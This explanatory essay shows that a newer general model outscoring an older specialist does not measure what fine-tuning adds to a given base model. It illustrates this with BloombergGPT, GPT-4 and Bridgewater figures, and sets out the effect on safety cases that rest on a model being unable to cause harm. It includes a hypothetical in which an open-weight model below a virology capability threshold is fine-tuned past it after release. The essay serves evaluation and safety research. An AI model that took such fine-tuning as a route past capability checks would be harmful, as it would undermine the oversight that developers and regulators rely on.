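# When a newer general model beats an older specialist, and what that says about fine-tuning a given base model

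## Two questions about specialised models

A large language model is a program that learns to predict and produce text by training on a very large body of writing. The best-known models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, are generalists, trained for broad use. A specialist is a model trained for a single field, such as finance or medicine. Since 2023, generalists have often outscored specialists in the specialists' own fields. The most cited case is GPT-4's lead over BloombergGPT, a finance model from the data company Bloomberg.

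A newer general model beating an older specialist does not show how much fine-tuning would add to a given base model. Some people nevertheless conclude from such results that specialised training no longer adds much. This matters for AI safety because, if they were right, a model that lacks a dangerous capability when its developer tests it should still lack it after other people have trained it further.

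### How developers train a model

Developers build a general-purpose model in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that set how strongly its internal nodes influence one another) whenever it makes a mistake. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

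Post-training comes next. The developer keeps adjusting the same weights, using far less computing power, so that the model follows instructions and does particular kinds of work well. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on chosen examples, typically questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and the training procedure rewards the good ones. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, the reward can come from that check without a human judge.

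Fine-tuning, in the broad sense, is any further training of an existing model's weights, whether on examples, on text from a field or by reinforcement learning. Much of a developer's own post-training is fine-tuning, and others with access to the weights can do more later. Writing a better prompt is not fine-tuning because it doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning can also cost very little compared with pretraining. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model.

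"Base model" has two meanings. Bengio and colleagues use it for the raw product of pretraining. People who fine-tune models often use it for whatever model they start from, which may be a released model that its developer has already post-trained. The looser meaning is the useful one for judging what fine-tuning adds, provided one says whether the starting model was raw or already post-trained.

Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, so anybody with the skill and hardware can fine-tune it. The developer cannot recall it afterwards. With a closed model, outsiders send requests to the developer's servers and never hold the weights, so they can fine-tune it only if the developer offers that as a service.

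### Three ways to make a specialist

The most expensive way to build a specialised model is to pretrain it from scratch on a mix of general text and text from the field. Wu and colleagues did this in *BloombergGPT* (2023), using a corpus that was about half general and half financial, according to the survey *Large Language Models in Finance* (2023). The survey lists two other finance models trained from scratch, Xuan Yuan 2.0 and Fin-T5, and reports that mixing public and financial data had become the trend.

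In continued pretraining, the developer takes an existing model and keeps training it to predict the next piece of text, but now on documents from the field. Meta made its programming model Code Llama this way from the general model Llama 2. Because continued pretraining changes the weights of an existing model, it is a kind of fine-tuning in the broad sense.

Task-directed fine-tuning also starts from an existing model but trains it on the task itself, using labelled examples or reinforcement learning that rewards correct performance. *FinGPT* (2023) took this approach, fine-tuning open models such as Meta's Llama on financial data instead of paying to pretrain its own.

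Someone who fine-tunes an existing model can measure what the fine-tuning added by testing the model before and after under the same conditions. A model trained from scratch has no earlier version to test, so one can compare it only with other models, which will differ from it in size, in data and usually in several other ways.

### The two questions

The first question is whether a later generalist beats an earlier specialist. The second is whether fine-tuning this particular base model still adds capability.

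A recent case from finance has figures for both. In June 2026, a team from the hedge fund Bridgewater published its results in Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*. The team wanted a model to sort documents as an experienced investor would, and set six tasks, including deciding whether a news article mattered to a senior investment professional and finding where the boilerplate began in an email. Leading general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged around 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. With prompts that Bridgewater's experts had worked on, their average rose to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%.

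The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, by reinforcement learning. Non-experts had labelled the training examples, and Bridgewater's experts re-examined only the examples where a model trained on those labels disagreed with the label given. The base model scored 44.8%. A standard recipe brought it to 73.5%, and several refinements brought it to 84.7%.

On the first question, the specialist's 84.7% beats the best generalist's 78.2% by 6.5 points. On the second, fine-tuning raised the base model's score from 44.8% to 84.7%, a gain of 39.9 points. If a newer generalist scored 90% on the same six tasks, the answer to the first question would change and the specialist would be out of date. The gain from fine-tuning would still be 39.9 points, because neither of the two scores used to calculate it would have changed.

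These figures deserve some caution. As The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out, they come from the companies' own internal evaluation, and Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, the service Bridgewater used for the training. The Bridgewater team also does not state which prompt it used for the 44.8%, which matters for the second question. Better prompts alone lifted the general models by something like 25 points, so if the base model had only the plain prompt, part of the 39.9-point gain may come from prompting rather than fine-tuning. Prompting is unlikely to explain all of it, but the gain from fine-tuning could be a good deal smaller than 39.9 points.

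The second question often includes another, which is whether fine-tuning adds less to each new base model than it did to the last. Someone who says that fine-tuning "doesn't do much any more" is usually claiming that it does. Checking this claim requires scores from before and after fine-tuning for several base models, old and new, on the same task. In an invented example with three models, fine-tuning raises the oldest from 30 to 60, the next from 50 to 70 and the newest from 65 to 75. The gain has shrunk from 30 points to 10, so the claim is true of this series. But the newest model still gains 10 points and ends up with the highest score. If the task requires a score of 70, the newest model reaches it only with fine-tuning.

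### Who needs which answer

A firm deciding whether to build a specialist model needs the answer to the first question, because it could instead wait and pay to use the next general model. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI at work, made the popular argument in a LinkedIn post that because GPT-4 had beaten BloombergGPT on almost all finance tasks with no special training, a company's proprietary data may be worth less than it thinks. In medicine, some companies' business depends on the answer. Axios (2026) reported a study in which general models outperformed specialised clinical ones, and noted that the assumed advantage of specialists had given the clinical AI company OpenEvidence and its peers potential protection against competitors such as OpenAI. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues,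 2025) had already reported a similar result.

General models have not always beaten specialists. The *FinGPT* developers wrote in 2023 that specialists often outperformed general models, which they attributed to private data. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li and colleagues, 2023) described the early studies as mixed, with general models beating fine-tuned ones on some tasks and failing on others. Lower cost might also justify keeping a specialist after a newer model has passed it on accuracy. Bridgewater's model cost about a fourteenth as much per task as the general models.

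An evaluator needs the answer to the second question to decide whether a test result will hold after release. Three terms come up often in that work.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether, and how well, a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. Testers can hardly have the model carry out a real attack, so they use proxy tasks. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes these as tasks chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out a real attack either.

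A capability threshold is the level of performance at which a developer or regulator treats a capability as dangerous. Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that the leading developers' safety policies set such thresholds and call for extra precautions above them.

An inability argument is the claim that a model is safe to release because, even without its safeguards, it lacks the capability to cause a given harm. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes this from a case for release that depends on the model reliably refusing dangerous requests.

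In a hypothetical example, a company wants to publish the weights of a new model. Its testers write 100 questions about rescuing failed steps in growing a virus in the laboratory, and biosecurity experts advise a threshold of 60 correct answers, at which a model would be of real help to a novice. The model gets 35, and the company argues that it is not capable enough to be dangerous. After the release, somebody fine-tunes it on a few thousand solved laboratory problems. The company was right about this use of its model if the score rises to 45, but wrong if it rises to 65, even though its test was accurate at the time. Another company's newer general model scores 80 without fine-tuning. That score may matter in estimating how much extra risk the release created, but it does not help predict whether the fine-tuned model will score 45 or 65.

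*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes arguments of this kind as developers' main ground for saying that the systems of the time could not cause a catastrophe. Developers can no longer rely on such arguments for some of the strongest models. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Safeguards offer less protection for open-weight models, because users can remove them more easily once they have the weights, so the safety of an open-weight release depends more on the model being unable to cause serious harm.

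The claim can be very strong. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", which includes fine-tuning. Clymer and colleagues make the same demand in more modest terms, requiring the developer to show that the model still fails the proxy tasks after fine-tuning and will keep failing them for as long as it is in use. They give open release as a case where people could train new capabilities into a model.

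### The mistaken inference

Mollick was advising firms and drew no conclusion about safety tests. To get from an observation like his to a conclusion about safety, one has to argue roughly as follows:

1. A developer trained a specialist for some field, and a later generalist with no special training scored higher in that field.
2. So the specialised training gave the developer no lasting lead.
3. So fine-tuning adds little to a model's capability. **(This is the step that fails.)**
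4. Evaluators have tested a particular model and found it below the capability threshold.
5. Since fine-tuning adds little, the model will stay below the threshold whoever fine-tunes it, and fine-tuning the evaluated model is no concern.

Steps 1 and 2 may well be true, and they may be all that matters to a firm planning a budget. The mistake in step 3 is to treat a model's lead over other models as its gain over its own starting point. Step 1 uses only the specialist's score and the generalist's. To learn what fine-tuning adds, one would also need either the score of the specialist's base model before the specialised training or the generalist's score after some fine-tuning of its own. If the specialist was trained from scratch, as BloombergGPT was, the comparison involves no fine-tuning of an existing model.

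Someone who believes step 3 can still test it by fine-tuning the model in question. On some tasks the score may barely change, which would be evidence for step 3. Even then, step 5 would depend on how far below the threshold the model started, because a gain of five points is enough for a model that starts three points short but not for one that starts thirty points short.

Researchers who produce results of the step 1 kind do not always go on to step 3. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) used better prompting alone to make GPT-4 outperform Med-PaLM 2, a medical specialist that Google had made by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2. In their conclusion, they still called fine-tuning an important line of research that might add to the gains from prompting.

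## How the two comparisons differ, in numbers

Four scores are enough to put both questions into numbers. All of them come from the same test under the same conditions:

- b1, the score of an old base model
- s1, the score of the specialist that somebody made by fine-tuning the old base
- b2, the score of a new base model
- s2, the score of the specialist that somebody makes by fine-tuning the new base

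In the example below, the developers of both base models post-trained them before release. If only one had been post-trained, the difference between the two models would include the effect of that post-training.

Fine-tuning headroom is a specialist's score minus its base model's score, so it is H1 = s1 − b1 for the old model and H2 = s2 − b2 for the new one. The generation gain, G = b2 − b1, is the improvement from the old base model to the new one.

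### When the new model overtakes the old specialist

The new base model's lead over the old specialist is b2 − s1. Subtracting b1 from both scores leaves the difference between them unchanged, so:

b2 − s1 = (b2 − b1) − (s1 − b1) = G − H1

The new base therefore beats the old specialist exactly when G is larger than H1. H2 does not appear in the expression because this comparison does not require fine-tuning the new model.

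Suppose the old base model answers b1 = 40% of questions correctly, the old specialist s1 = 55%, the new base model b2 = 70% and the new specialist s2 = 82%. Fine-tuning added 15 points to the old base, and the new base scores 30 points higher than the old base without any specialised training. The new base therefore leads the old specialist by 30 − 15 = 15 points. Fine-tuning the new base adds 12 points, but that lead would still be 15 points if fine-tuning added 2 points or 25.

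When a newer general model overtakes an older specialist, the specialised training must have added less to the old model (H1) than the change of generation did (G). A firm that spent a year on the specialist might reasonably wish it had waited for the newer model.

The newer model's lead doesn't show that H1 was small. If we know only that s1 is 55 and b2 is 70, we can't tell whether the old base scored 54 or 10. If it scored 54, fine-tuning added 1 point and the new generation added 16. If it scored 10, fine-tuning added 45 points and the new generation added 60. The lead is 15 points either way. We also can't tell from the lead where the generation gain came from. The new model's developer may have trained it on a great deal of text from the specialist's field, in which case training on the field's material still helped, but the developer did it earlier and for all the model's users.

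The table lists the scores that each question needs.

| Question | Scores needed | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new base overtaken the old specialist? | s1 and b2 | Yes, by 15 points |
| How much did fine-tuning add to the old base? | b1 and s1 | 15 points |
| How much does fine-tuning add to the new base? | b2 and s2 | 12 points |
| Has headroom shrunk? | All four | Yes, by 3 points |
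| Does the fine-tuned new model reach a threshold? | s2 and the threshold | Yes, if the threshold is 80 |

Calculating each headroom requires a specialist and the base model it was fine-tuned from. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT from scratch, so it has no base model and therefore no b1, and the identity does not apply to it.

### How a shrinking gain can cross a threshold

Suppose the test measures a dangerous capability and the developer sets the threshold at 80. The new base model scores 70 and passes the safety test, but its fine-tuned version scores 82 and fails.

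Headroom (H), the number of points fine-tuning can add, shrank from 15 for the old base model to 12 for the new one. Fine-tuning takes a model with base score b to a threshold T whenever H is at least T − b. That gap was 40 points for the old base and is 10 for the new one, so fine-tuning can take only the new base to the threshold.

The same four scores show how specialists change from one generation to the next:

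s2 − s1 = G − (H1 − H2)

In the example, the new specialist's lead over the old one is 30 − 3 = 27 points. The new specialist beats the old one unless headroom falls by more than the base model's score rises. Once b2 is above s1, headroom could fall to zero and s2 would still be higher than s1. Fine-tuning would have to lower the new base model's score by at least 15 points to bring it down to the old specialist's level. For someone worried about a threshold, an overtaken specialist is therefore mildly bad news, because the new model already scores higher on the test than the fine-tuned version of the old one did.

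The next table varies s2 and keeps b1, s1 and b2 fixed, so the new base leads the old specialist by 15 points in every row.

| s2 | H2 | Compared with H1 = 15 | Does the fine-tuned model reach 80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | Headroom has vanished | No |
| 75 | 5 | Headroom has shrunk by two-thirds | No |
| 82 | 12 | Headroom has shrunk slightly | Yes |
| 85 | 15 | Headroom is constant | Yes |
| 92 | 22 | Headroom has grown | Yes |

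A person who believes that fine-tuning has stopped mattering expects something like the top row.

### Points, errors removed and log-odds

So far, "shrunk" has meant a fall in percentage points. By two other common measures, the gain in the main example grew.

One measure of the gain from fine-tuning is the share of errors it removes, (s − b) / (100 − b), where b is the base model's percentage score and s is its score after fine-tuning. The old base got 60 questions in 100 wrong, and fine-tuning corrected a net 15 of them, or 25%. The new base got 30 wrong, and fine-tuning corrected a net 12, or 40%. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) used this measure on a language model because skills that start low gain more points for the same effort.

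The other measure is the change in log-odds. The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Fine-tuning raised the old model's odds from 40/60 to 55/45, a factor of 1.83, and the new model's from 70/30 to 82/18, a factor of 1.95. The changes in log-odds are the natural logarithms of those factors, 0.61 and 0.67.

| Measure | Old base, 40 to 55 | New base, 70 to 82 | Headroom has |
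|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 15 | 12 | shrunk |
| Share of errors removed | 25% | 40% | grown |
| Log-odds | 0.61 | 0.67 | grown |

A percentage point adds more log-odds when the score is near either end of the range. Going from 85% to 95% adds 1.21, while going from 55% to 65% adds 0.42. Many people would agree that the last few errors are harder to remove, and statistical models of test performance often assume this. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which estimates the capabilities of many AI models from their benchmark scores, treats the log-odds of a score as a linear function of the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. If that is a good description, equal steps in log-odds on one benchmark are equal steps in capability. Log-odds are less practical at the very top, because a perfect score has infinite odds. *The Price of Intelligence* moves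 scores of exactly 0 or 1 inward by 0.001. If s2 were 100, the new model's gain would be about 6.1 with that adjustment and about 3.7 with an adjustment of 0.01.

The share of errors removed and the log-odds can also disagree with each other. With the other three scores fixed, all three measures agree that headroom has shrunk if s2 is below 77.5. Between 77.5 and about 81, the share of errors removed has grown while points and log-odds have fallen. From there up to 85 only points have fallen, and above 85 everything has grown. The reason is that a gain in log-odds has two parts:

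log-odds gain = −ln(1 − share of errors removed) + ln(s / b)

The last term is the proportional growth in right answers, which the share of errors removed doesn't include. This growth is usually smaller for a model that started with a high score, because it already got most answers right. Leaving the term out therefore makes strong base models look better compared with weaker ones.

Education researchers, who face the same problem when comparing students, call the share of errors removed "normalized gain". Physics teachers have used it since the 1990s to compare classes that start a course at different levels. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) used the scores of 4,551 science and mathematics students to compare normalized gain with a measure that divides the gain by the spread of scores. They concluded that normalized gain is biased in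 favour of groups with high starting scores. A rise from 25% to 40% in the share of errors removed is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning has become more powerful, much as a fall in the gain from 15 points to 12 is weak evidence that it has become less powerful.

### Which conclusions depend on the scale

Measurement theory can sort out which of these claims are safe. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, give an example from memory research. Over a longer delay, recall falls by 0.30 among people who have studied a list lightly and by 0.16 among people who have studied it more. If the chance of recall rises with memory strength along a curve, the same loss of strength can produce both drops, so these figures don't establish that the lightly studied memories faded faster. The comparison of recall rates is sound, but comparing memory strengths requires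 a justified scale for strength. *The Scaling and Modeling of Pay* reports a reversal in real data. Education appeared to raise women's pay less than men's when the researchers analysed pay in currency, but more when they analysed its logarithm.

Claims about order don't have this problem. A score of 70 stays above a score of 55 in points, log-odds or any other scale that keeps better scores above worse ones. The claims that the new base has overtaken the old specialist and that the fine-tuned model has reached the threshold are both about order, so they hold on all of these scales.

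The claim that headroom has shrunk compares two gains, and the order of the scores alone often can't settle it. In the example, fine-tuning raised the old base from 40 to 55 and the new base from 70 to 82. Because these ranges don't overlap, it is always possible to rescale the scores, without changing their order, so that the old gain is larger and headroom shrinks, or so that the new gain is larger and headroom grows. This is true whenever a new base has overtaken a specialist and fine-tuning improved both bases. Anyone claiming a trend therefore has to defend a choice of scale, even in this situation, which people cite as proof of shrinking headroom.

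Some patterns do settle whether headroom fell. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* sets out the general result that rescaling can remove a difference between two effects when the lines on the graph do not cross, but not when the order of the values reverses. Headroom fell on every increasing scale if fine-tuning improved the old base and damaged the new one, or if the new base started higher than the old one and its specialist finished lower. *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization* (2026) reports an example of the second pattern. Fine-tuning raised the rate at which a small coding model correctly carried out one type of program improvement from 29% to 96%, and raised a larger model's rate from 68% to 95%. The larger model's range lies inside the smaller one's, so its gain is smaller on any increasing scale. But the larger base, at 68%, had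 not overtaken the smaller specialist.

The right measure depends on its use. Percentage points are the easiest to explain, and they suit cases where the threshold is set in points. The share of errors removed suits tasks where each mistake matters and the question is how many fine-tuning could eliminate. Log-odds are probably best for comparing gains from different starting scores, as long as the scores aren't too close to 0 or 100. It makes sense to report more than one measure for any claim about a trend.

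*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to match the improvement from fine-tuning or a similar technique. It allows headroom and generation gain to be measured in the same unit. If fine-tuning has a compute-equivalent gain of 5, a later model of the same family overtakes the specialist once its developer uses more than 5 times the base model's training compute. One of the paper's cases is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On several benchmarks it beat GPT-3, which Davidson and colleagues estimate took 20 times as much compute to train. They worked from other people's published results and often could give only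 lower bounds, so the individual figures are rough.

### Ceilings

No score can exceed 100, so a base that scores b has at most 100 − b points of headroom. In the example, that limit is 60 points for the old base and 30 for the new one. If a new base scores above 100 − H1, which is 85 in the example, its headroom must be smaller than the old base's, however well the fine-tuning works. This threshold is lower when the original gain is larger. Fine-tuning added 39.9 points to Bridgewater's document-sorting model, and it could not add that much to any base that already scored more than 60.1% on the same tasks.

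The ceiling can produce a trend by itself. For example, a fine-tuning method that always corrected 30% of a model's wrong answers and spoiled 5% of its right ones would add 16 points to a base that scores 40 and 5.5 points to one that scores 70, but would take 1.5 points from one that scores 90. The gain shrinks because a stronger base has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil.

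Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, found something close to this in real data. They trained a small model to write a hint for each question about an image, then added the hint to the tested model's prompt without fine-tuning the tested model. Across 17 combinations of model and benchmark, the gain averaged 0.98 points where the model already scored at least 85%, and 6.17 points elsewhere. When they divided each gain by the number of points the model could still gain, its relation to the starting score was weak and statistically insignificant. The hints corrected about the same proportion of the remaining mistakes for strong and weak models, so strong models gained fewer points mostly because they had fewer mistakes left to correct.

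*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the leading models and their scores are approaching the highest level that seems attainable. Fine-tuning a leading model will appear to add almost nothing on such a benchmark, even if it adds a lot on harder questions that the benchmark doesn't contain.

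The highest attainable score may also be below 100. Some benchmarks have wrong answer keys, and Akhtar and colleagues mention a coding benchmark whose automatic checks rejected working programs. If a tenth of the questions in the example were unanswerable for such reasons, the new base would have 20 points left to gain instead of 30, and its 12-point gain would be 60% of the possible improvement. *More with Less* (2026) describes a model for satellite and aerial images. Its captions already scored about 0.88 on a similarity measure before fine-tuning, which left that score flat or slightly worse. The model's score for finding objects in images started near zero and rose as much as 7.6-fold.

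The room above a model's score limits its possible gain but does not predict the actual gain. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.047) between that room and the gain from automatic prompt improvement. A model with a low score may still learn nothing from the training it gets. So a small gain on a base score of 95 is nearly uninformative, whereas a small gain on a base score of 40 is evidence that this fine-tuning does little for the task.

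Levelling off on one measure may also hide continued progress on another. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained image-generating models of increasing size. As the models grew, their performance at predicting images began to level off near its estimated limit, but their performance at classifying images after fine-tuning kept improving.

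When a benchmark is saturated, the remedy is a harder test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a way to link easy and hard benchmarks on a single capability scale, using the scores of models tested on several of them. This allows comparisons between model generations that no single test could cover. But if a base model and its fine-tuned version have only been scored on a saturated benchmark, both still have to be tested on a harder one.

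### Headroom belongs to a method and a budget

H2 is the gain from fine-tuning the new base model with a stated method, dataset and amount of training. It depends on who did the fine-tuning and how, so it is not a fixed property of the model, although the notation makes it look like one.

The amount of data can affect whether fine-tuning helps or hurts. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) describes adapting a medical-imaging model to a cheap handheld ultrasound probe. Fine-tuning on two images made the model's measurements significantly worse. From four images upward, the measurements improved steadily with more images, but the study was too small to show that any fine-tuned version beat the original. *Fine Flood Forecasts* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a global river model on local records helped overall but made 22% of individual cases worse.

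Further rounds of training can add to the first round's gains, and the pattern may differ between easy and hard problems. Strozzi had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, write short text-editing programs, and then trained it on the ones that passed an exact check. On the easier set of problems, the first round raised the share it could solve within eight attempts by 6.4 points, and the second round raised it by another 2.3. On the harder set, the gains were 3.2 and 3.9 points. Stopping after one round would have understated the headroom on both sets.

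The result also depended on the number of attempts. Strozzi's fine-tuned model beat its base with eight attempts per problem but lost to it with 64. The fine-tuned model had become more likely to produce a solution early, but it could not solve a wider range of problems. H can therefore be positive or negative for the same pair of models, depending on how many attempts the test allows, so both models need the same number of attempts.

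The gain from fine-tuning also depends on the task measured. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuning that produced InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, improved instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but did not improve performance on many other language benchmarks.

All four scores contain chance error. For a score s, written as a proportion, on a test of n questions, the standard error is roughly the square root of s(1 − s)/n. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of about 4 points for a model that answers half the questions correctly on a 164-question coding test. A change in headroom combines the errors of all four scores, so if the test in the example had 100 questions and the errors were independent, the 3-point fall from H1 to H2 would have a standard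 error of about 9 points. Distinguishing that fall from chance at the usual 95% level would take roughly 3,600 questions.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, not just by their totals, since both tend to do badly on the same questions. This method suits a base model and its fine-tuned version, and it usually reduces the number of questions needed. Showing that headroom has shrunk by a few points still takes a much larger test than showing that a new base model has overtaken an old specialist by 15 points.

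## BloombergGPT and GPT-4

Only two of the four scores exist for the best-known example of a generalist beating a specialist. Researchers have results for BloombergGPT (s1) and GPT-4 (b2) on the same financial tests. The b1 score is missing, and there is no s2 because the researchers who tested GPT-4 did not fine-tune it.

### What Bloomberg built

Bloomberg's engineers wanted a model that would do very well on financial text and still be competent at everything else. *BloombergGPT* describes a training set of about 709 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with 363 billion from financial documents dated between March 2007 and July 2022 and 345 billion from general collections such as Wikipedia and large archives of web pages. Most of the financial text (298 billion tokens) came from websites that Bloomberg had identified as financially relevant. The rest was news, company filings and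 press releases, along with 5 billion tokens written by Bloomberg's journalists and analysts.

The model had 50.6 billion parameters, or weights. The team trained it for about 53 days on 512 specialised chips and stopped after 569 billion tokens, about 80% of the collection, because the model was no longer getting better at predicting text held back from training.

BloombergGPT uses the architecture of BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, but none of its weights. An architecture sets out the kinds of layers a network has and how they connect. Bloomberg chose its own dimensions for the network, filled it with random numbers and trained it from there. BLOOM's weights would not have fitted, because BLOOM is about three and a half times as large. People still often describe BloombergGPT as a version of BLOOM. *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models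 with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025) calls it "built upon the BLOOM model". When Bloomberg announced the model, The Decoder wrote that the team had used BLOOM as its "base architecture", which is accurate but easy to misread.

BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 on five public financial tests, and BLOOM averaged 54.4. Because they are separate models, the difference of about 8 points doesn't measure how much fine-tuning could improve BLOOM, as it would if BloombergGPT were a fine-tuned BLOOM. BLOOM had more parameters and more than twice the training compute, but only a third of its training text was English.

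### The missing twin

Bloomberg tested its model against the open general models BLOOM, GPT-NeoX and OPT-66B. The table shows average scores on the five public tests and on five of Bloomberg's internal tests, in which a model classifies a text as positive, negative or neutral about a company or country.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Compute, relative to BloombergGPT | Public financial tests | Internal sentiment tests |
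|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergGPT | 50.6 | 569 | 1.00 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 | 472 | 0.33 | 51.9 | 29.2 |
| OPT-66B | 66 | 300 | 0.69 | 53.0 | 35.8 |
| BLOOM-176B | 176 | 366 | 2.24 | 54.4 | 33.4 |

Bloomberg did not train an otherwise identical model on general text alone, so comparing BloombergGPT's scores with those of the three other models does not isolate the effect of the financial data.

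A rough way around this is to check whether BloombergGPT's lead over OPT-66B, the closest of the three in size, is bigger in finance than elsewhere. The lead is 9.5 points on the public financial tests and between 1.6 and 3.2 points on four groups of general tests, which fits the idea that the financial text added several points. But on a fifth group, reading comprehension, BloombergGPT leads by 11 points on material that has nothing to do with finance. Two models can evidently differ that much for other reasons, so I would not use this comparison to put a number on the financial text's contribution.

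The lead on the internal tests is even larger, but harder to interpret. On sentiment in company news, BloombergGPT had an F1 score of 79.6, and the other three models scored between 14 and 21. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when a model finds most of the right cases and raises few false alarms. Random guessing among three labels would score at least 33. Models that score lower than that are probably mishandling the prompt, regardless of their financial knowledge. The Bloomberg team gave every model the same plain prompt, with a few solved examples and no description of the task. The team also thought the test texts, without their labels, were probably in BloombergGPT's training data.

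### GPT-4 on the same tests

In July 2023, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* tested OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 on eight public financial datasets, using prompts alone. It took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's published results, which covered five of the eight datasets. It also listed the best models trained specifically for each task. The table shows each general model's best result across the prompts tested.

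| Test | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, financial news (PhraseBank) | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment, news and microblogs (FiQA) | 75.07 | 78.33 | 88.11 | 87.09 |
| Sentiment, tweets about stocks | no score | 70.05 | 72.12 | 71.96 |
| Headlines about gold prices | 82.20 | 74.84 | 86.00 | 95.36 |
| Entity recognition | 60.82 | 51.52 | 56.71 | 82.70 |
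| Relation extraction | no score | 29.53 | 46.87 | 56.30 |
| Questions on company reports (FinQA) | no score | 63.87 | 78.03 | 68.90 |
| Linked questions on company reports (ConvFinQA) | 43.41 | 59.86 | 76.48 | 61.24 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tests they share, and the widest margins are too large to dismiss. On ConvFinQA, where each question builds on the one before and most need arithmetic, GPT-4 led by 33 points, even though it was probably given a harder version of the test. Bloomberg gave its model the correct answers to the earlier questions in each conversation, while Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 its own earlier answers, including any mistakes.

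The narrow margins are less reliable because the tests differed. GPT-4 led by 3.8 points on headlines, but its version of the test had six categories and Bloomberg's had nine. On FiQA, each team made its own split between training and test examples.

BloombergGPT beat GPT-4 only at entity recognition, the task of picking out the people, organisations and places named in a text, in this case financial agreements. This win is poor evidence that financial training helped. The margin was 4 points on a test of 98 items, which could easily be chance, and GPT-NeoX, a smaller general model, also beat GPT-4, with a score of 60.98.

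### Small models that beat GPT-4

The last column, which people usually leave out when they retell this story, covers models that are far smaller than GPT-4 and do only one task each. On headlines, a fine-tuned version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, beat GPT-4 by 9 points. Another small fine-tuned model also won by 9 points on relation extraction, where a model has to work out how two named entities in a company filing are connected. On entity recognition, GPT-4 lost by 26 points to a conditional random field, which is an older statistical method for labelling the words in a sentence, not a language model.

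On the three sentiment tests, GPT-4 and the task-trained models scored within about two points of each other. GPT-4 scored higher on both question-answering tests, but on FinQA it did so only when asked to reason step by step. It scored 78.03 with that prompt and 68.79 when asked directly, compared with 68.90 for the task-trained model.

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT, the most famous financial specialist, but lost clearly to cheaper specialists on three of the eight tasks. Li and colleagues therefore suggested general models for the simpler tasks and called pretraining plus fine-tuning "still a leading option" for complicated ones, such as extracting structured information.

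Their entity-recognition results also include something close to a comparison Bloomberg never made, between the same model trained with and without financial data. The conditional random field scored 17.20 when its training examples came from a general collection, and 82.70 when they came from financial agreements like those in the test. The method was the same, so the 65-point difference comes from the examples, which shows how much data from the right field can matter on a narrow task. A language model would probably gain much less, because it has already learned a lot about names from pretraining, while a conditional random field starts with nothing.

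### What else differed

BloombergGPT and GPT-4 differ in at least five ways, and the scores cannot separate them.

| | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 50.6 billion parameters | Undisclosed, but Li and colleagues take it to be larger |
| Training data | 51% financial | Undisclosed |
| Post-training | None reported | Included reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| Date | Data to July 2022, paper in March 2023 | Released in March 2023, tested in July 2023 |
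| Prompting | Solved examples only | Prompts by Li and colleagues, some asking for step-by-step reasoning |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that Bloomberg published its paper, so GPT-4 beating BloombergGPT is a doubtful example of a new model overtaking an old one. It looks more like a large, heavily post-trained model beating a smaller one that had only been pretrained.

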